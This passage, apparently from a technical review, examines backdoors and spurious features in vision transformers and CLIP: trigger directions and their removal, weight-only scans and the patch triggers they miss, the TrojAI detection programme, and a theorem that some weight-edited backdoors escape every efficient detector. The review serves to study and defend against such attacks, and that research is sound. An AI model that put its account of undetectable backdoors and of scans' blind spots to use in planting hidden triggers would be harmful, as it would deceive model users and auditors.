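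A trigger can cover the whole image and still not be detected early. Blended is also a distributed trigger, but Karayalçin and colleagues group it with the static ones because the model has to recognise a different piece of the picture at each position. Early detection seems to depend on whether the trigger leaves a similar trace in every patch.

For static triggers, the all-token direction instead worked best in the earliest layers, before attention had moved the information between tokens. For WaNet, BPP and InputAware (an attack that generates a new trigger for each image), it didn't reach the trigger's own success rate in the early layers. The information may still have been there, because when a trigger changes each image differently, the changes partly cancel in the average, and a fixed vector can't reproduce them.

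The results for subtraction are harder to interpret because recovered accuracy often kept rising in layers after the CLS token had received the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that some backdoor activity may remain in other tokens, or that subtracting the direction in late layers stops the model from ever predicting the target class. The loss of recall after orthogonalisation makes the second explanation more plausible.

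A given attack produced similar curves across datasets and poisoning rates, although the curves differed somewhat at 1% poisoning, where many attacks were only partly successful. The researchers also tested two other architectures, DeiT-S and Swin-S, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. The CLS direction (or its equivalent in Swin) worked only in the last few layers with BadNets, but from around the middle of the network with WaNet. These results support the general pattern, but they cover only two attacks on one dataset.

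### Adversarial perturbations and the backdoor

Changes to an image that are too small to see can also cause a model without a backdoor to make mistakes. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the model's error and adjusts the pixels to increase it, within a fixed limit. In untargeted PGD, any wrong class counts as a success.

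If a backdoor gives the model an easy route to one class, adversarially perturbed images might tend to be misclassified as that class. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found this in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Backdoored models assigned most perturbed images to the attacker's class, whichever of the ten it was, while a clean model spread them almost evenly across the classes. The perturbed images also produced features similar to those of triggered images. The researchers used these findings to repair the model without needing the trigger, by fine-tuning it on perturbed images with correct labels. This should weaken the link between the trigger's features and the attacker's class.

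Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the connection holds in ViTs and whether the perturbations use the trigger direction. They perturbed clean images by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the CLS token and the trigger direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, based on 3,200 images per model. The last two columns give the average similarity, first for images that moved to the attacker's class and then for the rest.

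| Attack | Moved to attacker's class (%) | Similarity at layer 6 | Similarity at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.6 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| Blended | 0.2 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.00 |
| TrojanNN | 0.7 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 4.0 | 0.68 / −0.13 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| BPP | 41.5 | 0.80 / 0.23 | 0.87 / 0.12 |

If the errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about 1% would go to the attacker's class. BPP's share is far above that, and the shares for Blended and TrojanNN are slightly below it. The shares for BadNets and WaNet are somewhat above it, but other classes in those models received similar shares.

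The similarities differ more clearly between attacks. For WaNet and BPP, perturbations that reached the attacker's class already resembled the trigger at layer 6. For BadNets, the resemblance appeared only near the output and stayed weak. Any image the model assigns to the attacker's class should resemble the trigger somewhat there, because the trigger direction includes part of the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD can exploit invisible triggers because its limit allows only invisible changes. A visible sticker changes pixels by much more than 8 levels.

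The share of errors that go to the attacker's class also varies too much to be a reliable warning. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, it ranged from 16% to 38%, while an even spread over nine classes would give about 11%. On TinyImageNet, it was 69.5% for SSBA with 10% poisoning and 3.8% with 5%, although both backdoors worked on about 99% of triggered images.

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that Niu and colleagues' finding is largely confined to datasets with few classes, but the number of classes can't fully explain the disagreement. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted PGD on a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset Niu and colleagues used, and found that the attacker's class was among the least common errors. For WaNet, only 1.03% of the images were assigned to that class. They reason that PGD crosses the nearest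 class boundary, which for most images isn't the one leading to the backdoor. So an even spread of errors is not evidence that a model is clean.

Karayalçin and colleagues also started from triggered images and used PGD to move them out of the attacker's class. For most attacks on CIFAR-100, between a fifth and a third of the images returned to their true class. In later layers, the change in the CLS token usually pointed strongly against the trigger direction, often even when the image ended up in another wrong class. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image than a clean one. Karayalçin and colleagues think their result explains this, since PGD first has to reverse the backdoor's effect. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence near the output, where an image can hardly leave the attacker's class without moving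 away from a direction that partly represents that class.

### Why this is not yet a defence

Without the trigger, there are no pairs of images to subtract. Karayalçin and colleagues say that using their method in practice would require reconstructing the trigger first, and they leave finding the direction without the trigger to future work. Their scan of the weights does not need the trigger, but it misses several attacks.

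Trigger reconstruction can fail, as when Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target class for Yuan and colleagues' BadViT model. Averaging activations over images with the wrong pattern would still produce a direction, because any consistent change to a set of images does. Removing that direction could reduce accuracy on a class the backdoor doesn't target and leave the backdoor in place.

One could also collect triggered images from those a filter flags. The calculation doesn't need pairs, since the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. But the filter would have to be accurate. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 15% of the images flagged by Doan and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 test against BadNets would contain it. The average over the flagged images would include 15% of the trigger's effect, mixed with whatever distinguishes the false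 alarms from ordinary images, such as small or unusual objects. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't test how much of this mixing the method tolerates.

Someone who does have the trigger must instead work out when the repair is complete. Abad and colleagues studied this in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using the same average difference between triggered and clean activations. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, they gradually moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction. The average probability of the attacker's class rose smoothly from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the end. This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to ViTs.

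They then applied several repairs, including fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contained the known trigger. The original trigger's success rate usually fell to about chance, but other patterns that looked nothing like it could often still make the model predict the attacker's class. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the model's response to one pattern but left the underlying weakness in its features.

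Their evidence for that weakness is less conclusive than the success rates suggest, because optimised pixel changes can also push images towards a chosen class in clean models. But it does expose a gap in the ViT results, because Karayalçin and colleagues measured success after orthogonalisation only with the original trigger. The 6.7% success rate shows that this trigger mostly stopped working, but not whether a different pattern could still reach the attacker's class. Orthogonalisation is more likely to prevent that than fine-tuning on one trigger, since it removes the direction itself, but only a test with other patterns could confirm it.

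The trigger direction is currently more useful for research than for auditing. A backdoor provides a feature whose cause and intended effect are known, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it, which they can't do for most features of a trained model. For example, they could compare the known direction with those found by methods that aren't given the trigger, such as sparse autoencoders.

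### The same idea applied to spurious features

An average difference can also represent a background or another accidental cue. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) used one to reduce bias in ViT classifiers without retraining them. It compared two groups from the same class, one common in the training data and one rare, for example by subtracting the average activation for landbirds on water from the average for landbirds on land. Both groups show landbirds, so the difference should mostly reflect the background. However, the groups are less closely matched than in the trigger case because they contain different photographs, and any other difference between them also ends up in the vector.

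They then removed this "bias vector" in two ways. In the single-layer version, they calculated a vector for the CLS token at each layer, used a validation set to choose the best one, and removed its direction from every token at every layer:

$$x' = x - r\,r^{\top} x$$

This is the formula for weight orthogonalisation applied to activations, again with $r$ of length 1. The full version removes a separate direction for each layer and token position.

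The table shows results on Waterbirds and two sets of face photographs. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious cue. In UTKFace, it predicts gender, and age is the spurious cue. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. Where Gupta and colleagues tried vectors from both classes, the table gives the result for the one with the higher worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO, the training method from Sagawa and colleagues' study, gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly.

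| Dataset | No correction | Single layer | Full | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.46 / 89.43 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 83.95 / 92.49 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 64.84 / 94.15 | 62.22 / 93.47 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| UTKFace | 74.3 / 84.5 | 79.67 / 88.20 | 50.98 / 74.37 | 81.6 / 85.9 |

The single-layer version raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds, 17 on CelebA and 5 on UTKFace, with at most a small loss in average accuracy. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors from the middle to late layers worked best. The full version did even better on Waterbirds but lowered UTKFace's worst-group accuracy by 23 points, and the vector from the other class lowered it further, to 47.11%. On UTKFace, these directions must have included information that the model needed to recognise gender. Karayalçin and colleagues' edited models failed in a similar way when they lost the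 target class. An auditor couldn't have predicted which version would help without labelled test data.

GroupDRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Its figures come from earlier work rather than a new run on the same ViTs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The paper also reports a worst-group accuracy of 77.67% and an average of 72.99% for a language dataset, which is an error because the worst group can't exceed the average. This doesn't invalidate the image results, but it is a reason to replicate them.

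The bias vector requires almost as much prior knowledge as the trigger direction. Gupta and colleagues needed training images labelled with both the class and the cue, and more labelled images to choose a layer. The rare group may also be very small. Waterbirds has roughly 180 training images of landbirds on water and about a third as many of waterbirds on land, which may be one reason the landbird vector worked better. An auditor who has these group labels could also retrain the model using Sagawa and colleagues' method, which needs the same kind of labels. The vector avoids retraining, which matters when the original training is too expensive to repeat.

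## Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

An auditor needs the trigger to compute the trigger direction, but some backdoors leave traces in the weights that an auditor can find without any images. Karayalçin and colleagues designed a scan for such traces in ViTs. It takes about a minute per model and finds backdoors triggered by slight warps or colour changes, but misses those triggered by small patches. A recent theoretical result suggests that no efficient scan could find every backdoor.

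### Why channel-based scans don't carry over to ViTs

Tests that cover, drop or mask patches can expose a trigger only once a triggered image arrives, and by then the model is already in use. A public repository could instead scan the weights of every model before offering it for download, without collecting images suited to each model's task.

Scans of this kind exist for convolutional networks. Each channel in a convolutional layer applies one learned filter across the whole image. Methods such as *Data-Free Backdoor Removal Based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) examine each channel's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the channel's output can change when its input changes slightly. A channel that has learned to detect a trigger may react much more strongly than the others.

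A ViT's residual stream has no equivalent of these channels. A feature can be a direction that mixes many of the 768 coordinates, so a backdoor doesn't have to make any single coordinate stand out. Without the trigger, an auditor doesn't know which direction to check. However, the weights contain one set of directions with a known meaning, the ones the final classifier uses to score the classes.

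### Comparing early layers with the classifier

The classifier scores class $i$ by taking the dot product of the final image vector with a readout vector $c_i$ of 768 learned numbers. The scan multiplies $c_i$ into the attention and MLP output matrices $W$ of the first few layers, the same matrices that the researchers edited to remove the trigger direction. Each column of an MLP's output matrix is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, so its entry in $c_i^{\top} W$ measures how strongly that neuron pushes towards class $i$, or away from it if the entry is negative.

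The class's score is the number of entries whose size exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$s_i = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left\{\left|c_i^{\top} W\right|_j > t\right\}$$

The index $j$ runs over all the columns of the matrices in the scan. For example, let the readout vector be (0.6, 0.8) and let $W$ have three columns, (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.3, −0.9). The entries are the dot products of the readout vector with these columns, which are 0.7, 0 and −0.9. With $t$ = 0.6, two entries have absolute values above the threshold, so the score is 2.

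The scan then compares the highest-scoring class with the others:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std of the other scores},\; t)}$$

The standard deviation covers every score except the highest. If $Z$ is above 3, the scan flags the model and reports the top class as the suspected target. Suppose ten classes score 14, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The gap between the top two is 11, and the standard deviation of the last nine is about 0.99. If $t$ is below 0.99, $Z$ is about 11 and the scan flags the model. The other classes serve as the baseline, so the auditor doesn't need a clean model for comparison.

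In a clean model, early layers should seldom push strongly towards one class, because they haven't yet combined the information needed to recognise an object. A backdoor can determine the class from much less information, such as a slight warp visible in every patch. Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless later layers change it, so training could create a shortcut from an early detector to the attacker's class.

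Early alignment is only indirect evidence. The classifier reads the CLS token, so anything an early layer adds to a patch token must pass through attention to reach the classifier, and attention can change its direction. A clean model might also link a simple cue, such as a colour, to one class.

### Which backdoors the scan finds

Karayalçin and colleagues tested the scan on the *BackdoorBench* models. WaNet and BPP were easy to detect. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, WaNet's target class stood out for many combinations of threshold and number of layers. SSBA's stood out for fewer, which made it borderline, and TrojanNN showed no clear sign of a backdoor. The researchers found roughly the same pattern across datasets and poisoning rates, and concluded that the scan doesn't work at all for patch triggers like TrojanNN's.

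This largely agrees with their steering results, in which WaNet, BPP and SSBA reached the CLS token earlier than static triggers did. SSBA's borderline result shows that early arrival doesn't guarantee detection. The scan also complements attention heatmaps, which help locate small patches but did little against WaNet.

The researchers tried many thresholds and numbers of layers in a grid search. A rough calculation shows why the threshold matters. The first four layers of ViT-B/16 have 4 × (768 + 3,072) = 15,360 columns in these matrices. If the weights were random, the entries for each class would follow a bell curve, and about 41 of them, give or take 6, would exceed a threshold of three standard deviations by chance. A shortcut that added ten large entries would raise the target's score to about 51, which several of 100 classes could reach by chance. With a threshold of four standard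 deviations, only about one entry per class would exceed it. The target would then score about 11 and the next class about 4, so $Z$ would be about 7. An even higher threshold would start to exclude the shortcut's entries. Trained weights aren't random, so the right threshold for a real model could be quite different.

The number of layers scanned also matters. The later layers of a clean model should push towards particular classes, so scanning too many layers could hide the shortcut among ordinary computations, while scanning too few could miss the layer that creates it. An auditor examining an unknown model can't choose the number that makes the backdoor's target class stand out without already knowing that class. The choice hardly matters for WaNet, but it could determine whether the scan detects SSBA.

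The formula for the score counts the entries above $t$, but Karayalçin and colleagues also describe the score as the sum of those entries' values. The difference matters when only one entry in the whole model exceeds $t$, because the standard deviation of the other scores is then zero and $t$ replaces it. With counts, $Z$ is $1/t$, so any threshold below one third flags the model, whether or not it has a backdoor. With values, $Z$ is the entry divided by $t$, so the entry must be more than three times the threshold to flag the model. Anyone who reuses the scan with counts should fix the threshold in advance, since an auditor who tried enough thresholds could flag many clean models.

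Karayalçin and colleagues don't report how often the scan flags clean models. A repository would need a very low false-alarm rate, because backdoors are probably rare among the models it checks.

### Weight statistics in the TrojAI programme

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise compromised models from general statistics of their weights. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this on several kinds of model. The organisers trained models with and without backdoors, released some with labels and kept others secret for testing (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*).

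One team calculated statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, norm and singular values of the weight matrices and used them to train standard classifiers such as random forests. An attacker could reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, but many of these statistics would stay the same, as would the count in the readout-alignment scan.

The table gives this team's results for seven rounds. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random compromised model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy is lower for better predictions and rises sharply for confident wrong predictions.

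| Task | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

None of these rounds involved image classification, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a ViT classifier. The closest task is object detection, which had one of the two lowest AUCs. It was also the slowest, taking 34 hours for all the models compared with 9 to 50 minutes in the other rounds. The third malware round shows that a method can do well on one set of models and then much worse on a new set for the same task. The method's cross-entropy in that round was higher than 0.69, which a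 detector would get by always answering "50%" (using natural logarithms).

Reese and colleagues report that detectors often failed when moved from one domain to another, such as from images to language, and that adapting them took considerable work. Detection accuracy also fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a backdoor in a larger model can be spread over many small weight changes, none of which stands out. Larger models also yield more statistics, so the detector needs more example models to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models, though it took much more computation.

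Weight analysis worked better on models fine-tuned from a known clean model, because the detector could examine just the weight changes from fine-tuning. TrojAI's organisers made the problem harder by training models from scratch whenever they could. Many ViT users fine-tune a public model, so an auditor who can identify that model and trust that it is clean may have an easier task than TrojAI's teams did. The readout-alignment scan doesn't compare a model with the one it was fine-tuned from.

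Reese and colleagues also report spurious features that an attacker could exploit, which they call "natural Trojans". If a natural Trojan aligned an early layer with one class, a weight scan could flag a model that nobody had tampered with.

### A theoretical limit on detection

Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control over training could get around their scan fairly easily. A better scan might detect that attacker's backdoor, but Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claim that some backdoors would escape every efficient scan (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Their result covers pre-trained image classifiers, including ViTs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for detectors with full access to the weights, but only for networks with a single layer of random weights (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*,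 2022).

The new proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. The problem is to decide whether a set of $d$-dimensional samples comes from noise that is equally strong in every direction or from noise that is slightly stronger along one hidden direction $v$:

$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and at most about $\sqrt{d}$ non-zero coordinates, which would be 27 for $d$ = 768, and $\theta$ is the extra strength. The assumption is that when $\theta$ is small enough, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ can do much better than guessing. Researchers have linked this problem to finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, which is widely believed to be hard, but nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

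Let $G$ be any efficient detector that outputs 1 for "backdoored", let $\tilde{f}$ be the backdoored model, and let $f'$ be a clean reference model. Choudhary and colleagues prove that, under this assumption,

$$\left|\Pr[G(\tilde{f}) = 1] - \Pr[G(f') = 1]\right| \to 0$$

as the layers become wider. A detector that caught most of these backdoored models would therefore have to flag almost as many clean reference models. This holds even if the auditor can read every weight and knows the general method of attack.

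The attack changes only the fully connected layers that turn the final image vector into class scores. The readout-alignment scan checks the ViT's earlier attention and MLP layers for traces of a backdoor, so it would probably miss this attack.

The theorem gives no numerical limit for any particular width, such as 768, so it doesn't rule out a useful detector for today's models. The clean reference is also unusual because it is the original model with random noise added to some of its weights, and few honest suppliers would publish such a model. An auditor who could detect the noise might reject every model that contained it. Choudhary and colleagues consider such a detector unsound because the reference model behaves like the original. In their tests, the two agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. With a trusted copy of the original, an auditor could easily see that someone had changed the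 weights, but not whether the change was harmful.

The researchers tested the attack on three architectures and three datasets. On ViT-Small, the attack success rate was 99.6% on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 70.8% on GTSRB, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. They also tested three detectors that reconstruct triggers, using 90 backdoored models and 90 clean reference models across all nine combinations of architecture and dataset. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored and 31 clean models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored and 28 clean. UNICORN did slightly better, flagging 28 backdoored and 15 clean. That difference may not be due to chance alone, but it is too small for a practical audit.

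The theorem also limits what an auditor can learn by running the model on any images they choose, including by studying activations on clean images. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, but someone running the model may eventually receive a triggered image, which provides information that the weights and clean images lack. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detecting the attack by testing incoming images or the activations they produce. It also doesn't cover defences that examine the training data or act during training.

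Existing scans may still be useful against ordinary poisoning, because the theorem's attack requires editing the weights directly, which someone who only contributes images to a training set can't do.

Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on removing backdoors without detecting them first, but simple fine-tuning wasn't enough. They fine-tuned the changed layers for 20 epochs on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. For ViT-Small, the attack success rate stayed above 99% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 95.5% to 63.6% on SVHN and from 70.8% to 56.2% on GTSRB.

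## Tracing spurious features to attention heads

A weight scan can identify a suspicious class, but it doesn't show which cue the model relies on. Researchers have traced some spurious features to a small number of attention heads and reduced the features' influence by removing those heads' contributions. Most of this work uses CLIP because it represents images and text in the same vector space, which lets researchers describe a head's output in words. In most of the experiments, the researchers already knew which cue to look for.

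### Splitting an image vector into contributions

CLIP has an image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder, which are trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector into parts. The final CLS token is the sum of its starting vector and everything the attention and MLP layers added to it. A linear map $P$ then takes the CLS token into the space that images and texts share. Because the map is linear, it can act on each part separately. The part that token $i$ contributes through head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

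$$c_{i,\ell,h} = P\, a_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, z_i^{\ell-1}$$

Here $z_i^{\ell-1}$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $a_i^{\ell,h}$ is the CLS token's attention weight on it, and $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value matrix with its share of the layer's output map. The whole image vector is

$$M(I) = \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{i,\ell,h} + \text{MLP terms} + \text{starting CLS vector}$$

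The normalisation before $P$ is nonlinear, but its mean and scale are fixed once the model has processed an image, so the researchers could include them in the decomposition.

Adding up the terms for one head gives its total contribution. Subtracting the landbird text vector from the waterbird text vector gives a direction, and the dot product of each head's contribution with that direction measures the head's effect on the answer. A head with a positive dot product pushes the answer towards "waterbird", and one with a negative dot product pushes it towards "landbird".

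Suppose a photograph shows a landbird in front of a lake. A head that responds to objects contributes −0.9, a head that responds to backgrounds contributes +1.4, and the rest of the model contributes −0.1. The total is +0.4, so CLIP wrongly classifies the bird as a waterbird. If the background head's average contribution over the whole dataset is 0.1, replacing its contribution with that average gives −0.9 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.9, and the classification changes to landbird. This replacement, called mean-ablation, removes the part of the head's contribution that is specific to this image and keeps its average level.

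The same edit can make a correct prediction wrong if the background was making up for weak evidence about the bird. For a waterbird on water, the three contributions might be +0.3, +1.4 and −0.5, which add up to +1.2. After mean-ablation the total is −0.1, and CLIP predicts "landbird".

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find which layers contribute directly to the image vector. Replacing all the MLP contributions with their means at once lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 points on ViT-B/16, 1.1 on ViT-L/14 and 1.7 on ViT-H/14. Ablating all the attention layers before the last four also made little difference, but ablating the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. The researchers therefore concentrated on those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L.

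Adding up the terms for each token instead of each head gives a heatmap. Unlike raw attention and attention rollout, it accounts for the value vectors. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, it classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention and 60.6% for rollout. Like a raw attention map, though, it can highlight a patch because of information that earlier layers brought there from elsewhere.

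### Labelling a head with text

Since the contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, a sentence can serve as a label for a direction in a head's output. TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from Gandelsman and colleagues, starts with the head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote. It then proceeds in rounds:

1. Compute the dot product of every sentence vector with the head's contribution for every image.
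2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the other sentence vectors, then repeat.

For example, suppose a head's contributions for three images are (2, 0), (−2, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains "beach" (1, 0), "coast" (0.9, 0.1) and "red" (0, 1). The dot products have variances of about 2.7 for "beach", 2.0 for "coast" and 0.7 for "red", so the first label is "beach". Removing the "beach" direction reduces "coast" to (0, 0.1) and leaves "red" unchanged, so the second label is "red". This third step stops the algorithm from choosing a near-synonym of an earlier label.

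Some heads received consistent labels. The top five for one ViT-L head were all shapes: an arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other heads seemed to specialise in colours, numbers of objects, letters or places. To test how much the labels captured, the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could describe, and mean-ablated everything outside the last four attention layers. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

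That result shows that the 60 directions together preserve most of what CLIP needs to classify ImageNet, but not that the first few labels describe what a head does. One head's top five labels were Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and a "serendipitous discovery". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, may respond to something missing from the pool, or may work only in combination with other heads.

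### Removing the background heads

For their Waterbirds experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues read the labels, decided by hand what each head did, and mean-ablated every head they had marked as "geolocation" or "image-location". They compared this with removing ten random heads, taking the best result from five random draws. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Worst group, unchanged | Worst group, random heads removed | Worst group, location heads removed | Overall accuracy |
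|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points on ViT-L without any training, while the best random draw of heads, used as a control, gained 10 points. Reporting only the best draw favours the control, so the 15-point difference is good evidence that the chosen heads mattered. On ViT-B, the advantage over random heads was only 5 points.

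On ViT-L, the edit raised accuracy on landbirds over water from 47.7% to 72.9% and lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water by just one point. On ViT-H, it raised accuracy on waterbirds over land to only 43.3% and lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%, as in the second worked example. The gap between the two backgrounds narrowed from 33 points to 19, but ViT-H also missed many waterbirds over water. Its low accuracy on its worst group, waterbirds over land, therefore comes from a general tendency to predict "landbird" as well as from the background.

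Reading and sorting 64 sets of labels is slow, and two people may sort them differently. Yeo and colleagues applied the same method and reached 62.3% on ViT-B, 61.8% on ViT-L and 58.7% on ViT-H. The ViT-L result is 11 points below the original, and the ViT-H result is 15 points above it. The unchanged models also scored differently in the two studies (by 13 points for ViT-H), so the choice of heads can't fully explain these gaps.

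### Finding the heads from the model's mistakes

Yeo and colleagues compared CLIP's right and wrong answers instead of reading labels. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), uses only images whose background conflicts with the bird (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The background probably influenced CLIP more than the bird did when CLIP got such an image wrong, and less when it got the image right.

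For each image, the method finds the head that contributes most to the choice between the two classes. It then calculates how often each head ranks first among the wrong answers and among the right ones. A head counts as spurious if its share of wrong answers exceeds its share of right ones by more than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of heads that ever ranked first. With $K$ = 5, the threshold is 0.2, so a head that ranks first in 55% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones counts as spurious, because the difference is 0.4. Reversing the subtraction identifies heads that help with the class itself.

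The correction has two parts. LTC mean-ablates the spurious heads, and it strengthens the class heads with the help of a language model, GPT-4o, which lists visual differences between the classes. Each difference becomes a direction $u$, the normalised difference between two text vectors, and the method changes a class head's output $z$ to

$$z + u\,\frac{z \cdot u}{u \cdot u}$$

This doubles the part of $z$ that lies along $u$. The second step proved more effective than ablation alone, so LTC's results don't measure only the benefit of removing spurious heads. But a language model asked how waterbirds differ from landbirds may mention where they live, as in the paper's example pair of "water background" and "land background". Strengthening that direction would reinforce the shortcut.

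The table gives, as a percentage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Roboshot and Ortho-Cali are competing methods that remove unwanted directions from whole image vectors and whole text vectors. JTT ("just train twice") trains a small classifier on CLIP's output, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
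| Heads chosen from TextSpan labels | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Roboshot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| LTC, true group labels | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC, predicted group labels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| JTT with LTC | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

With true group labels, LTC beat the best of the other training-free methods by 5.2 points on ViT-B, 1.3 on ViT-L and 10.6 on ViT-H. These figures don't match the abstract's claim of a gain above 50% over such methods. Training a small classifier with JTT worked better than LTC alone on the two larger models, and combining the two worked best.

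LTC requires background labels as well as bird labels. Gupta and colleagues needed the same background information for their bias vector, and it takes effort to collect. LTC doesn't need many of these labels, since Yeo and colleagues could locate the best heads with a fifth of them. CLIP can also predict the backgrounds, though results are somewhat worse on ViT-B, and someone still has to specify land and water as the options.

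Ablating the spurious heads found on Waterbirds helped only slightly on CounterAnimal. This dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with a harder set in which the backgrounds mislead CLIP. When Yeo and colleagues ablated the heads, accuracy on the hard set rose by 0.4 points on ViT-B, 0.2 on ViT-L and 1.1 on ViT-H. Ablating the heads chosen from TextSpan labels lowered hard-set accuracy on all three models. A head that carries misleading information about one set of birds may carry useful information about other animals.

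The effects were larger for gender bias. In generated pictures of people at work, CLIP recognised some occupations much more reliably for one gender than for the other. LTC reduced the average gap for the ten most biased occupations from 74.0 to 10.0 points on ViT-B, from 54.7 to 18.0 on ViT-L and from 67.7 to 27.4 on ViT-H. The reduction across all the test occupations was smaller, for example from 16.3 to 9.4 points on ViT-B.

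In the same study, Yeo and colleagues changed the task from recognising the bird to recognising the background, and found that a different head mattered most. Removing that head damaged background recognition much more than removing the ones LTC had flagged. They conclude that the flagged heads link a background to a bird class, rather than simply representing the background. A person who read the labels could easily call both kinds of head "location" and remove one that wasn't causing the error. For gender, the two sets of heads were the same.

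### Choosing heads by performance alone

If a few heads carry harmful information, an engineer could remove heads by trial and error without working out what they do. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to image search, where CLIP has to find the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse.

They first disabled each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP model in turn. Disabling the single most harmful head raised mean recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Mean recall averages how often the right picture is among the first one, five or ten results. Disabling all the heads whose individual removal had helped raised it to 82.5%. Disabling the same heads on separate test images gave a smaller gain, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

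Their Attention Ablation Technique (AAT) searches for a good combination of heads to suppress, using 1,000 pairs of images and captions. One version is a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful sets of heads. The other learns a gate for each head by gradient descent. To suppress a head, the genetic version multiplies the attention on all patch tokens by 0.1 and rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if the CLS token's attention was 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the patches, the new weights would be 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 and 0.08/0.28 = 0.29, so the head would pass on much less of the image.

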